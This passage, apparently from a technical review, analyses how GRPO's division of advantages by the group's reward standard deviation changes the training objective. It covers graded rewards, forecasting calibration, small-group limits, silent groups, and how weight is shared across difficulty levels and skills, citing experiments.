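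This reply assumes that the model can solve every question. A small constructed example shows what may happen if it can't. Suppose a weak model cannot distinguish between ten multiple-choice questions, so it chooses A, B and C with the same probabilities on all ten. A is correct for four of the questions, B for three and C for three. The average solve rate is highest, at 0.40, if the model always answers A. The arcsine objective is highest if the model answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. This raises the objective from 1.257 to 1.272 per question compared with always answering A, but lowers the average solve rate to 0.38.

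The two objectives can therefore have different maxima when capacity is limited. In this case the division lowers the average solve rate by two points but raises the solve rate on six questions from 0 to 0.1. Someone who can sample several answers and check them might well prefer that outcome, which is one motive for the Pass@K objectives discussed later. The objectives don't always conflict. With only two candidate answers, always giving the one that is correct more often maximises both, because 2·arcsin(√p) and 2·arcsin(√(1−p)) always add up to π.

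Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform over the identity, which is p itself, and they are not sure why the arcsine would be a good choice. This gives some support to critics of the division, since it makes plain ascent the default. But Davis and Recht don't claim that the arcsine does harm, and they think its practical effect on a set of many questions is hard to guess.

Their comparison is with two standard losses for training classifiers, the log loss and the hinge loss. Both penalise mistakes, on different scales, and with enough data they produce similar classifiers. People judge classifiers by error rate, and neither loss equals it, but hardly anyone calls the losses biased for that reason. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a training objective must equal the reported metric. It is less reassuring when the model has limited capacity, because which mistakes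 remain then depends on the scale of the penalty. I think the argument for bias shows that GRPO has a different objective, but not whether the resulting models are worse.

### Rewards that are not simply right or wrong

The arcsine result holds only when rewards take two values, because the average reward then determines the standard deviation. Graded rewards can have the same average but different standard deviations. The two values don't have to be 0 and 1, since subtracting the mean and dividing by σ turns rewards of −1 and 1 into the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1.

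Suppose a program's reward is the share of tests it passes, and two programming tasks both have an average reward of 0.5. On the first, the model's programs pass either every test or none, so σ = 0.5. On the second, half of them pass 45% of the tests and half pass 55%, so σ = 0.05. Dividing by σ gives the second task a multiplier ten times as large as the first task's. Because the averages are equal, no function of the average reward can have this weighting as its derivative. The weight also no longer measures difficulty, since it differs between two tasks with the same average reward.

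In small groups, the division can also change the direction of a single question's update. With right-or-wrong rewards it can't do so on average, and *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) relies on this. It selects training questions whose gradients point the same way as the gradient on a trusted validation set, so it needs the normalised gradient to have the right direction. The paper also gives a counterexample showing that the division can change the average direction with other rewards.

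In the counterexample a model chooses among three answers with probability 1/3 each. The answers earn rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and each has one adjustable parameter, its logit, which raises its probability. The average reward is 4/3. The true gradient moves each logit by the answer's probability times its reward minus the average, which gives

(−4, −1, 5)/9.

The middle answer is slightly worse than average, so its logit should fall.

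Now sample groups of two and divide by σ. If the two rewards differ, their mean lies halfway between them and σ is half the gap. The better answer therefore has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap is. The middle answer wins against the first as often as it loses to the third, and its wins and losses cancel. The average update is

(−2, 0, 2)/9,

which leaves the middle logit alone. Without the division, groups of two give half the true gradient, pointing in exactly the right direction.

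The angle between the two directions is about 11 degrees, so the normalised update still raises the average reward. With rewards of 0, 1 and 100, the angle would be almost 30 degrees. The effect also depends on small groups, because in a very large group σ approaches the same fixed number for every answer and the direction is correct again. Yang and colleagues present the example as proof that the two-value assumption is necessary, not as evidence of a large error in practice.

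Subtracting a KL penalty from each answer's reward before normalising can unintentionally turn right-or-wrong rewards into graded ones. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider programs that do this in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. The subtraction would be harmless if the objective were the average reward, since reward and penalty would just add up. With GRPO, the division rescales the penalty too, so the update no longer climbs the arcsine objective minus the intended penalty.

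When all eight answers in a group are correct, their verdicts are identical, so without a penalty every advantage is zero. If the penalty is part of the reward, the rewards differ only by small differences in penalty. Dividing by the rewards' standard deviation enlarges these differences to the size of ordinary advantages, even if the penalty's coefficient is tiny. Yao and colleagues recommend computing the advantages from the checker's verdicts alone and adding the penalty afterwards.

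Some rewards, such as a bonus for being different, depend on the other answers in the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group mean already changes the objective for such rewards. The division changes it further. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on prompts with four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus equal to the share of the other answers in the group that differed. With groups of four, theory predicts that the best option ends up with 87.5% of the probability without the division and 68.6% with it. The trained models reached 87.8% and 69.5%.

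Here the division changes where training settles as well as the path it takes. The division happened to help, since the policy that maximises the total reward puts only 53.7% on the best option. But with groups of six the predicted shift was almost zero. On a second task, matching the spread of opinion in surveys, Gao and colleagues found slightly larger errors with the division at a group size of four.

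### Probability forecasts

The damage is clearest in a task where the model must report probabilities. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to search news articles and forecast events such as policy decisions. The reward is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. One such rule is the negative of the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the reported probabilities and what happened (1 for the actual outcome, 0 for the others).

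All forecasts in a group concern the same event, so the program scores them against the same outcome. The spread of their scores depends on which outcome that is. Write q(j) for the true probability of outcome j and σ_j for the standard deviation of the scores if j occurs. Ye and colleagues prove that, for large groups and a fixed set of evidence, the normalised update pulls the reports towards probabilities proportional to

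q(j)/(σ_j + ε)

in place of q(j). The two agree only if every outcome produces the same spread.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and a group of forecasts is scattered narrowly around 0.8. Under the Brier score, the spread of scores is proportional to the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so it is four times as large if the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the spread makes the weights 0.8/1 for "yes" and 0.2/4 for "no", which moves the target from 0.8 to about 0.94. If the forecasts follow, the spreads become even more unequal and the target moves closer to 1. In this simplified case, only ε or the loss of all scatter in the forecasts stops the drift to certainty.

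With more than two outcomes, the distortion can make the reported distribution overconfident, flatten it, or shift probability from one outcome to another. The event in the example has only two outcomes, but the arcsine result doesn't apply to it because the reward is a graded score for a probability, not a right-or-wrong mark for an answer.

Ye and colleagues tested the prediction on GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available model with 106 billion parameters. They compared pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they used the division, with the Brier score as the reward in one pair and a logarithmic score in the other. They evaluated every saved checkpoint on 230 events from a later period. In both pairs, the run with the division got progressively worse on both scores, including the one not used as its reward. The differences at the final checkpoint were statistically significant.

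The share of events for which the model gave the actual outcome the highest probability did not differ significantly with and without the division. Most of the loss was in reliability, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, and the forecasts with the division were too extreme. This fits the theory, because pushing a forecast from 0.8 to 0.94 makes the probability less accurate without changing which outcome is ranked most likely.

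## How small groups limit the extra weight

For right-or-wrong rewards, the difficulty weight 1/√(p(1−p)) has no upper limit. It is about 10 for a question that the model solves once in a hundred attempts and about 100 for one it solves once in ten thousand. These figures assume a group large enough to measure such solve rates. In a group of eight answers, the smallest nonzero share of successes is one eighth, so the standard deviation is either zero or at least about 0.331. Dividing by it therefore multiplies a nonzero advantage by at most about 3.

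### The weight at a given group size

The method that Davis and Recht use for finite groups, averaging over the number s of correct answers among the other G − 1, also gives the exact weight. If the answer in hand is correct, the group has s + 1 successes and the answer's normalised advantage is √((G−1−s)/(s+1)). If it is wrong, the group has s successes and the advantage is −√(s/(G−s)). The gap between the two is

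√((G−1−s)/(s+1)) + √(s/(G−s)),

and the difficulty weight is the average of this gap over the possible values of s, which follow a binomial distribution with G − 1 trials and success probability p.

With eight answers, the gaps for s = 0 to 7 are 2.65, 2.11, 1.87, 1.77, 1.77, 1.87, 2.11 and 2.65. At p = 0.5, middle values of s are the most likely, and the average gap is 1.86. At p = 0.05, the other seven answers are usually all wrong, so the average rises to 2.47. As p approaches 0, s is almost always 0 and the weight approaches √(G−1), or 2.65, which is also the advantage of a lone success in a group of eight. Because the weight is an average of the gaps, it can't exceed the largest of them, 2.65.

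The table applies the formula to three group sizes.

| Solve rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | Large-group formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.27 | 4.34 | 4.59 |
| 0.01 | 2.61 | 3.73 | 6.74 | 10.05 |
| Approaching 0 | 2.65 | 3.87 | 7.94 | no limit |
| Highest weight relative to p = 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 4.00 | no limit |

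With eight answers per question, the division raises the weight of the hardest questions relative to an evenly split one by a factor of at most about 1.4. The same limit applies to nearly solved questions, because the formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p. With groups of two or three, the division does not change the relative weights, because every mixed group (one with both correct and wrong answers) has the same standard deviation.

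Using small groups can reverse the direction in which GRPO resolves a trade-off. In the earlier example, large-group GRPO moves towards a change that raises one question's solve rate from 0.1 by one percentage point and lowers another's from 0.5 by 1.3 points. In groups of eight, the weighted gain is 2.33 and the weighted loss is 2.41, so GRPO moves away from the change, as plain ascent on the average solve rate does. Groups of sixteen are large enough for GRPO to move towards the change again.

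The large-group formula also understates how much the effective gradient weight falls as p moves away from 0.5. Bay and Yearick average σ over groups of a given size, which gives the average factor multiplying the contrast between correct and wrong answers. At p = 0.05, the large-group factor is 44% of its value at p = 0.5. For groups of eight, the corresponding figure is 25%, not far above the 19% for the unnormalised update.

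*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit using ψ = arcsin(√p) in place of the solve rate p. Since the arcsine objective is 2ψ, the large-group update gives every unit of ψ the same weight. In a finite group of G answers, the weight is roughly constant in the middle and drops towards zero within about 1/√G of each end, measured in ψ. With eight answers, these end regions cover solve rates below about 12% and above about 88%. With 64, they cover only the outermost 1.6% at each end.

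With the usual ε of one millionth, the large-group weight could reach about a million, so group size limits the weight long before ε does. Raising ε to 0.1 lowers the ceiling for groups of eight from 2.65 to 2.03 and the greatest possible ratio from 1.43 to 1.33.

### Choosing the group size by difficulty

How large must a group be before the large-group formula describes it? Bay and Yearick calculate the group size at which a question receives a given share of its large-group weight. To reach 95%, a question needs 11 answers at p = 0.5, 36 at p = 0.1 and 69 at p = 0.05. Their approximate rule is

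G ≈ 1/(8δp(1−p)),

where δ is the shortfall that one is willing to accept. The rule is too optimistic for small groups at the extremes. For the question at p = 0.05 it gives 53 instead of 69.

They conclude that a uniform group size gives too many answers to questions of middling difficulty and too few to hard and easy ones. This follows only if the large-group weighting is the goal. Suppose a program gives 11 answers to a question at p = 0.5 and 69 to one at p = 0.05. Their weights are then about 1.9 and 4.4, which restores the harder question's advantage to 2.3 to 1, from the 1.3 to 1 it had with small groups. Someone who wants every percentage point of solve rate to count the same would see this as a drawback. Without division by the standard deviation, the same group sizes give weights of 0.91 and 0.99, so extra answers for hard questions make the estimate less noisy and hardly change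 the weighting.

### Silent groups

A silent group, in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, has only zero advantages. Its probability is

p^G + (1−p)^G.

With a group size of G = 8, the chance that all answers in a group receive the same reward, which makes every advantage zero, is under 1% at a solve rate of p = 0.5 and about 66% at p = 0.05. Another 28% of groups at p = 0.05 contain exactly one success, so the model learns about such a question mostly from these groups.

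Bay and Yearick apply the formula to Big-Math, a public collection of mathematics problems. For 215,608 of them, the dataset records how often the model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts. The expected share of silent groups is 59% with four answers per question, 44% with eight, 32% with sixteen and 17% with 64. They checked the formula by drawing small groups from the recorded attempts, and found that 43% were silent with eight answers and 30% with sixteen.

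About 11% of the problems had no successes or no failures in all 64 attempts, and Bay and Yearick count these as silent at every group size. This somewhat overstates the silent share, because a question with a 2% solve rate has a 27% chance of producing 64 failures in a row. The shares also describe one fixed model, and as a model improves, more groups become silent because every answer is correct. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run on 6,000 artificial questions, the silent share rose towards one.

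The weights in the table already include the silent groups, so subtracting them would count them twice. At p = 0.05, the average weight of 2.47 combines the 66% of groups that contribute nothing with the 34% that contribute 7.35 each on average. Without division by the standard deviation, the weight is (G−1)/G at every solve rate, also with silent groups included. In that case, hard questions still produce fewer mixed groups, but the larger contribution of each mixed group exactly offsets this.

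### Replacing the question or redrawing its answers

Silent groups take as much computation to generate as other groups, so many training programs avoid filling their batches with them. A program can discard a silent group and draw a different question, or keep the question and draw new groups of answers until one is mixed. These two practices affect the weighting differently.

DAPO, as Bay and Yearick describe it, uses dynamic sampling: it draws more questions than it needs, discards the silent groups and fills the batch with mixed ones. Discarding a silent group removes a zero from the sum, and the replacement comes from the same pool of questions. A question at p = 0.05 produces a mixed group about a third as often as one at p = 0.5, but its mixed groups contribute almost four times as much. The product is 1.33, the same ratio as before. Okonkwo and colleagues prove in general that discarding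 silent groups rescales the objective without changing its shape. Every question's weight grows by the same factor, one divided by the overall share of mixed groups. With 44% of groups silent, that factor is about 1.8.

Redrawing the same question does change the relative weights, because a hard question is then certain to appear with a mixed group. Each question's weight is its old weight divided by its probability of producing a mixed group, which for groups of eight is 34% at p = 0.05 and 99% at p = 0.5. The following table shows the weights for groups of this size, without the factor that dynamic sampling applies equally to all questions.

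| Treatment of silent groups | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the division, kept or replaced by other questions | 1.86 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| With the division, same question redrawn | 1.87 | 7.35 | 33.8 |
| Without the division, kept or replaced by other questions | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Without the division, same question redrawn | 0.88 | 2.60 | 11.3 |

Redrawing each group until it is mixed removes the ceiling on the weight. For small p, the weight is roughly 0.331/p, which grows faster than the large-group weight of 1/√p as p falls. Even the unnormalised update, which otherwise treats all solve rates alike, then favours hard and easy questions. Measured by the contrast, however, redrawing with the division weights questions more evenly, because the factor in front of the contrast is σ, which lies between 0.331 and 0.5 in any mixed group of eight. This comes close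 to counting every unit of log-odds the same, as critics of GRPO's neglect of hard questions ask. Redrawing requires much more sampling for hard questions, since a question at p = 0.01 needs about 13 groups on average to yield a mixed one, and the program would never stop drawing for a question the model never solves.

In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, the variant labelled DAPO improved fastest on the hardest questions and generated 3.5 times as many answers, mostly for very easy or very hard questions. This variant appears to redraw groups for the same question. If so, part of its lead comes from a change in weighting that DAPO's own procedure would not produce.

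Okonkwo and colleagues tested dynamic sampling on two Qwen2.5-Math models, with eight answers per question and 300 updates. It raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.7 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger, but required 2.9 and 2.4 times as many answers as plain GRPO. If their theorem describes these runs, the gain came from more mixed groups in each update rather than from favouring some questions over others.

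### Are advantages on hard questions too small?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, a different team from the one behind *GradAlign*, argue that small groups make a model learn too little from hard questions. Their argument starts from silent groups:

1. Silent groups produce no update, so only mixed groups matter for learning.
2. A mixed group has at least one success, so on hard questions the average share of successes in mixed groups is higher than p.
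3. GRPO uses that share as its baseline, so on average it subtracts too much from every reward.

Most of their analysis concerns the centred reward without the division. They compare it with the reward minus the true solve rate, R − p. In mixed groups, the expected share of successes is

(p − p^G)/(1 − p^G − (1−p)^G).

Suppose a question's true solve rate p is 0.05 and each group has eight answers. In mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers, the average share of correct answers is 0.149, almost three times p. The advantages in these groups are therefore too low by 0.099 on average. If p is below 1/G, where G is the group size, they are too low in every mixed group, because the share of correct answers is at least 1/G. On easy questions, the advantages are too high on average.

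The calculation is correct, but the error appears only when the silent groups are left out. In an all-wrong group, the baseline is 0 instead of 0.05, so the advantages are too high by 0.05. This happens in 66% of groups and cancels the error in the other 34%, where the advantages are too low by 0.099. Yang and colleagues state that their result doesn't make the baseline biased over all groups.

A silent group adds zero to the update whether or not one counts it. Over all groups, the unnormalised update gives every question the same difficulty weight, and this remains true if the training program replaces silent groups with groups from other questions. Considering only mixed groups is justified only if the program instead redraws the same question until it gets a mixed group, and the table shows that hard questions then gain weight. The conditional error therefore does not imply that a model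 learns too little from hard questions. Yang and colleagues switched off filtering in every run they report, including those labelled DAPO.

They also consider correct answers separately. In a mixed group, the expected centred reward of a correct answer is

((G−1)/G) × (1−p)/(1−p^(G−1)).

At p = 0.05 and G = 8, the expected advantage of a correct answer is 0.831, compared with a target of 0.95. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from centring on the group mean, which multiplies the expected advantage by 7/8 for every question. The shortfall is 12.5% at p = 0.05 and 11.8% at p = 0.5, so it hardly depends on difficulty over the harder half of the scale. With the leave-one-out baseline, the expected advantage is very slightly above the target. Conditioning on the group containing both right and wrong answers has a much larger effect on wrong answers to hard questions, raising their average penalty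 from 0.05 to 0.145.

An empirical check used questions that Qwen3-4B-Base had solved exactly once in eight attempts, with 128 more answers sampled for each. If one success in eight usually overstated the solve rate, most of these questions should have had fewer than 16 successes in 128. Only 24 of 50 questions from the MATH dataset and 15 of 50 from DAPO-Math-17k did. The theorem starts from a question's solve rate and describes the groups it produces. A training program has to infer the solve rate from a group, and that inference depends on how many questions of each difficulty the dataset contains.

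### The same shortfall with the division

Yang and colleagues prove that, even after division by σ, the expected advantage of a correct answer is below its large-group value of √((1−p)/p) on every question with a solve rate p below one half. At p = 0.05 and a group size of G = 8, it is 2.35 instead of 4.36.

This result does not depend on leaving out silent groups. A group with a correct answer is silent only if the other seven are also correct, which almost never happens on a hard question. The ratio of 2.35 to 4.36 is 54%, the same as the ratio of the finite-group weight, 2.47, to the large-group weight, 4.59. The theorem is about the upper limit on a correct answer's advantage, which is √(G−1) and is reached when only one of the G answers is correct. The large-group value exceeds this limit whenever p is below 1/G. Whether the shortfall is a bias again depends on the target. Groups of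 eight give hard questions too little weight compared with the arcsine objective, but still slightly too much compared with the average solve rate.

### A correction based on training history

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy and updates it after each batch. For each group, HA-DW measures the distance between C and the group's share of correct answers. If the share is below C, it treats the question as hard, multiplying the advantages of correct answers by the exponential of the distance and dividing those of wrong answers by the same factor. If the share is above C, it does the reverse. It then multiplies all the advantages by a constant λ.

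With C = 0.5 and one of eight answers correct, the distance is 0.375. Before the constant is applied, the correct answer's advantage is multiplied by 1.45 and each incorrect answer's by 0.69.

Because C is fixed before the batch, the adjusted advantage still depends only on whether the answer is correct and how many of the other answers in the group are correct, so Davis and Recht's formula also applies to HA-DW. With C = 0.5 and groups of eight, HA-DW raises the highest weight, relative to the weight at p = 0.5, from 1.43 to about 2.05. With C = 0.7, a nearly hopeless question receives about 1.5 times the weight of a nearly solved one. Whatever one thinks of the bias that motivated it, HA-DW gives extra weight to questions far from the model's current accuracy.

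Yang and colleagues prove that HA-DW reduces the conditional error if λ lies in a range that depends on the question's difficulty and on whether the answer is correct. In practice, however, they use one λ for all answers.

The HA-DW experiments used three models trained on about 7,500 MATH problems, with eight answers per question. Adding HA-DW to GRPO raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 49.6 to 52.5 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 25.7 to 27.1 for LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. Over five repeated runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, the gain on each benchmark was between 1.4 and 3.2 points and statistically significant. HA-DW also led to longer answers, but the average still rose from 46.5 to 48.0 when the total number of generated tokens was held equal. On MATH500, the improvement was concentrated in the hardest problems.

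The gains look real, but other results in the same paper make it doubtful that they come from correcting the effect of small groups. Doubling the group size to sixteen without HA-DW raises the highest relative weight to 2.00, about as much as HA-DW does at C = 0.5, but it raised the average score only from 46.5 to 47.0. HA-DW scored 47.4 with λ = 1 and 48.7 with λ = 1.3, so more than half of its 2.2-point gain over GRPO appeared only with the larger λ, which multiplies every advantage by the same number and leaves the relative weights of questions unchanged.

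## Which skills receive more of the training

The weights derived so far apply to single questions, but people who train models care more about skills, such as algebra or writing code. A skill's share of the training is the sum of its questions' weights. It depends on how many of those questions are in the data, how often the model solves them and, to a lesser extent, whether the training program divides by σ.

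### A model with three skills

In this example, a model has three equally common skills. It solves each question of the first skill 5% of the time, each question of the second 50% and each question of the third 95%. A skill's share of the total contrast weight is its effective gradient weight divided by the sum of all three skills' effective gradient weights.

| | Skill at 5% | Skill at 50% | Skill at 95% |
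|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division, any group size | 14% | 72% | 14% |
| With the division, groups of eight | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| With the division, large groups | 23% | 53% | 23% |

The middling skill has the largest share in every row. Dividing by the standard deviation moves about 19 percentage points from it to the other two skills in large groups, but only about 6 in groups of eight. If shares are counted by difficulty weight instead, each skill has a third without the division, and in large groups the division lowers the middling skill's share to 18% and raises the other two to 41% each.

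The example assumes that all questions of a skill are equally hard. A skill with an average solve rate of 50% could instead consist half of questions that the model solves 5% of the time and half of questions that it solves 95% of the time. With the division and large groups, the average factor in front of the contrast would then be 0.218 instead of 0.5. A skill's average solve rate therefore doesn't determine how much training it receives.

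### If the contrast differs between skills

The shares in the table describe the update only if the contrast between correct and wrong answers has the same length at every difficulty. If the hard skill's contrast were twice as long as the others, that skill would account for 24% of the total without the division and 38% with it in large groups. Whatever the lengths are, the division multiplies the ratio of the hard skill's share to the middling skill's share by 2.29 in large groups and by 1.33 in groups of eight. The middling skill therefore always loses share, but finding the size of each share requires measuring the gradients.

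In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on several tasks at once, drawing equally from each, and measured each task's gradient. In one set of runs, the tasks were programming, a number puzzle, the MATH problems and questions about financial tables. In the other, they were basic arithmetic and two sets of harder mathematics problems. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for programming as for MATH. It was up to 33 times as large for arithmetic as for the harder mathematics, which means the arithmetic gradient was up to 5.7 times as long.

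These differences are larger than dividing by the standard deviation could produce. The runs used 16 answers per question, and with right-or-wrong rewards the multipliers of two mixed groups of that size differ by a factor of at most about 2.1. Wu and colleagues also gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format, so the formula is only approximate here. The arithmetic result is also the reverse of what we would expect if all skills had equal contrasts. The trained models solved between 95% and 99% of the arithmetic test questions, so the factor multiplying the contrast should be small and the gradient short.

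Wu and colleagues found no explanation in the rewards, the advantages or the lengths of the questions and answers. Perhaps the gradients of arithmetic questions add up because the questions are so alike, while the gradients of more varied problems partly cancel. Within one task, however, larger absolute advantages went with larger gradients. The assumption of equal contrasts is therefore more plausible for easy and hard questions of the same kind than for questions from different fields.

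The same experiments suggest that a skill that receives a large share of the update does not necessarily improve much. Programming had the longest gradients in the first set of runs but one of the smallest increases in reward. Wu and colleagues also drew more questions from tasks with longer gradients, which lowered the average test score in five of six comparisons.

### Shares on a real set of problems

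How much weight the division moves in practice depends on how many questions are very easy or very hard. Bay and Yearick calculated this for Big-Math, using the recorded solve rates of Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, the division raises the share of the total contrast weight on questions with solve rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. It lowers the share on questions with solve rates between 40% and 60% from 22.8% to 17.5%. The questions that Llama never solved (4.0%) or always solved (7.2%) get no weight with or without the division.

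With groups of eight, the shift is about a quarter as large. Bay and Yearick simulated 150 steps of training on 6,000 questions, with starting solve rates drawn from Big-Math. The extreme questions received 14.3% of the weight without the division and 17.0% with it.

In the simulation, the quarter of the questions that were hardest at the start reached an average solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But Bay and Yearick gave each simulated question its own parameter instead of training a language model, so progress on one question could not affect another. The simulation therefore has none of the trade-offs between questions that make the weighting matter in a language model.

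The gap between 0.99 and 0.88 may also come more from the step size than from the weighting. In groups of eight, the division makes the average update at least 2.1 times as large on every question, including those of medium difficulty. If both runs used the same learning rate, the one without the division learned more slowly. Ignoring sampling noise, a simulated question that rises from 10% to 88% without the division would reach about 97% in the same number of steps if the learning rate were 2.1 times as high.

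### How the emphasis moves during training

A skill's difficulty changes as the model improves. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracks the same 1,495 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, through one GRPO run, because a question can go from hard to medium to easy during training. The next table tracks the three example skills in the same way, listing their shares of contrast weight in the same order as their solve rates.

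| Stage | Solve rates | Without the division | With it, groups of eight | With it, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1%, 5%, 50% | 3%, 15%, 81% | 4%, 19%, 76% | 12%, 27%, 61% |
| Middle | 5%, 50%, 95% | 14%, 72%, 14% | 17%, 66%, 17% | 23%, 53%, 23% |
| Late | 50%, 95%, 99% | 81%, 15%, 3% | 76%, 19%, 4% | 61%, 27%, 12% |

The division adds weight only to the two skills that the model mostly fails early in training, and only to the two that it has almost mastered late in training. It raises their combined share from 19% to 39% in large groups and to 24% in groups of eight.

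This late emphasis is concentrated in rare failures. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) plots the advantages during a GRPO run. As accuracy rises, most of them shrink towards zero, while failures become fewer and their advantages more negative. The paper warns that such sparse corrections could be unstable.

The extra weight falls mostly on almost-mastered skills only when training succeeds on the data. Some questions never go from failed to nearly solved. If the model never solves a question, the advantages in its groups are all zero, so dividing by the standard deviation never gives it any weight. If the data contain many questions that the model rarely solves, some of the extra weight also stays on hard questions until late in training.

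At that stage, the division may make little difference. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH problems of all levels, 68% of which it could solve at the start. Accuracy on the training questions ended at about 86% whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by the batch's, or did not divide at all. They point out that most groups gave no training signal, and that the remaining questions had similar solve rates and therefore similar divisors.

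### Results by difficulty

A test of whether the division changes which skills a model acquires would compare two language models trained identically on the same mixture of skills, except that only one uses the division. It would need groups large enough for the weighting to matter, and results broken down by how often the model solved each question at the start. None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions, so most of the evidence concerns the weight that questions receive rather than what the model learns as a result.

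The closest result comes from a smaller experiment by Ge and colleagues. They used another model to sort GSM8K into 4,695 easy and 1,909 hard questions, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with groups of eight. The three methods they compared subtract the same group mean and differ only in the divisor. The table gives accuracy after 500 steps, with the standard deviation over three repetitions. The last column covers MATH problems at difficulty level 2 of 5, which were not in the training data.

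| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the group | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Standard deviation of the batch | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

All methods used the learning rate that worked best for the update without division, so the choice of rate did not favour GRPO. The comparison with the batch divisor is more informative about the weighting, because both methods rescale the rewards but only GRPO's divisor differs between questions in the same batch. GRPO leads the batch-divisor method by 1.1 points on easy questions and 1.8 on hard ones. With three repetitions, the lead on hard questions is not much larger than the variation between runs.

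After 300 steps, GRPO led the update without division by about 3 points on the easy set and 7 on the hard set, which is consistent with extra weight on hard questions. But by the end of training, the lead had shrunk to 2.1 points on the easy set and 2.9 on the hard set. Division also reduced the final error rate by a larger proportion on the easy set (from 4.9% to 2.8%) than on the hard set (from 15.8% to 12.9%).

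Accuracy was higher in all three columns with division by the standard deviation. If the division only shifted weight between questions, accuracy should be lower on some of them. That loss should appear on questions of middling difficulty, which the experiment doesn't separate out. Ge and colleagues attribute the gains instead to a better step size for each question.

### Results by domain

In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied training data dominated by one domain. (Their method, DISCO, is unrelated to the *DisCO* of Li and colleagues.) They trained six small models on 4,000 questions from mathematics, open-domain question answering, multiple-choice reasoning and sentiment classification of film reviews. In each of four mixtures, one domain supplied 75% of the questions and the others about 8% each. The reward was 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

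Qwen2.5-0.5B trained with GRPO scored 16.6% on Natural Questions, the open-domain test, when open-domain questions dominated the training data, and about 14% when another domain did. Dividing by σ does not correct for this imbalance, because σ depends on the answers in one group, not on how many similar questions the data contain.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the models with Dr. GRPO. The table shows the change in score from GRPO to Dr. GRPO for four of the models, in percentage points averaged over the four mixtures. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, IMDB tests sentiment classification, and ARC tests multiple-choice reasoning.

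| Model | IMDB | GSM8K | MATH | Natural Questions | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.4 | +0.7 | +3.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.9 | −5.9 |

No domain gains or loses consistently. If the difficulty weighting caused the changes, removing the division should favour domains of moderate accuracy over very easy and very hard ones. The opposite happened for Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose scores without the division rose on IMDB (about 90% accuracy) and MATH (about 25%) and fell slightly on ARC (about 46%). The large drop on ARC in the last row comes mostly from one mixture, in which Dr. GRPO scored 50.7% and GRPO 72.2%.

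The lack of a pattern is unsurprising. These runs used groups of four, so dividing by σ could raise the weight of an extreme question relative to an evenly split one by at most about 7%. Dr. GRPO also drops response-length normalisation, which could easily have a larger effect. The experiment is good evidence that the make-up of the data affects which skills a model learns, but it can hardly test the effect of dividing by σ.

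### Whether hard questions repay extra weight

Experiments that vary the difficulty of the training questions but keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation give conflicting evidence on whether extra weight on very easy and very hard questions would produce extra skill. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that, for three models, training only on questions of medium difficulty gave average scores 0.5 to 1.0 points higher than training on all of them. Training only on the hard subset lowered the average by 5.8, 11.2 and 1.1 points. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) instead concludes that questions with low success rates contribute most of the benefit of GRPO training.

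The two papers may disagree less than they seem to, because they use "hard" for different questions. The first attributes the losses to questions that remain unsolved, while the second counts as hard any question that the starting model gets right less than a quarter of the time. At a solve rate of 20%, a group of eight answers contains at least one correct answer 83% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation can add weight to questions like these, but not to questions that never yield a correct answer.

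### Skills with different kinds of reward

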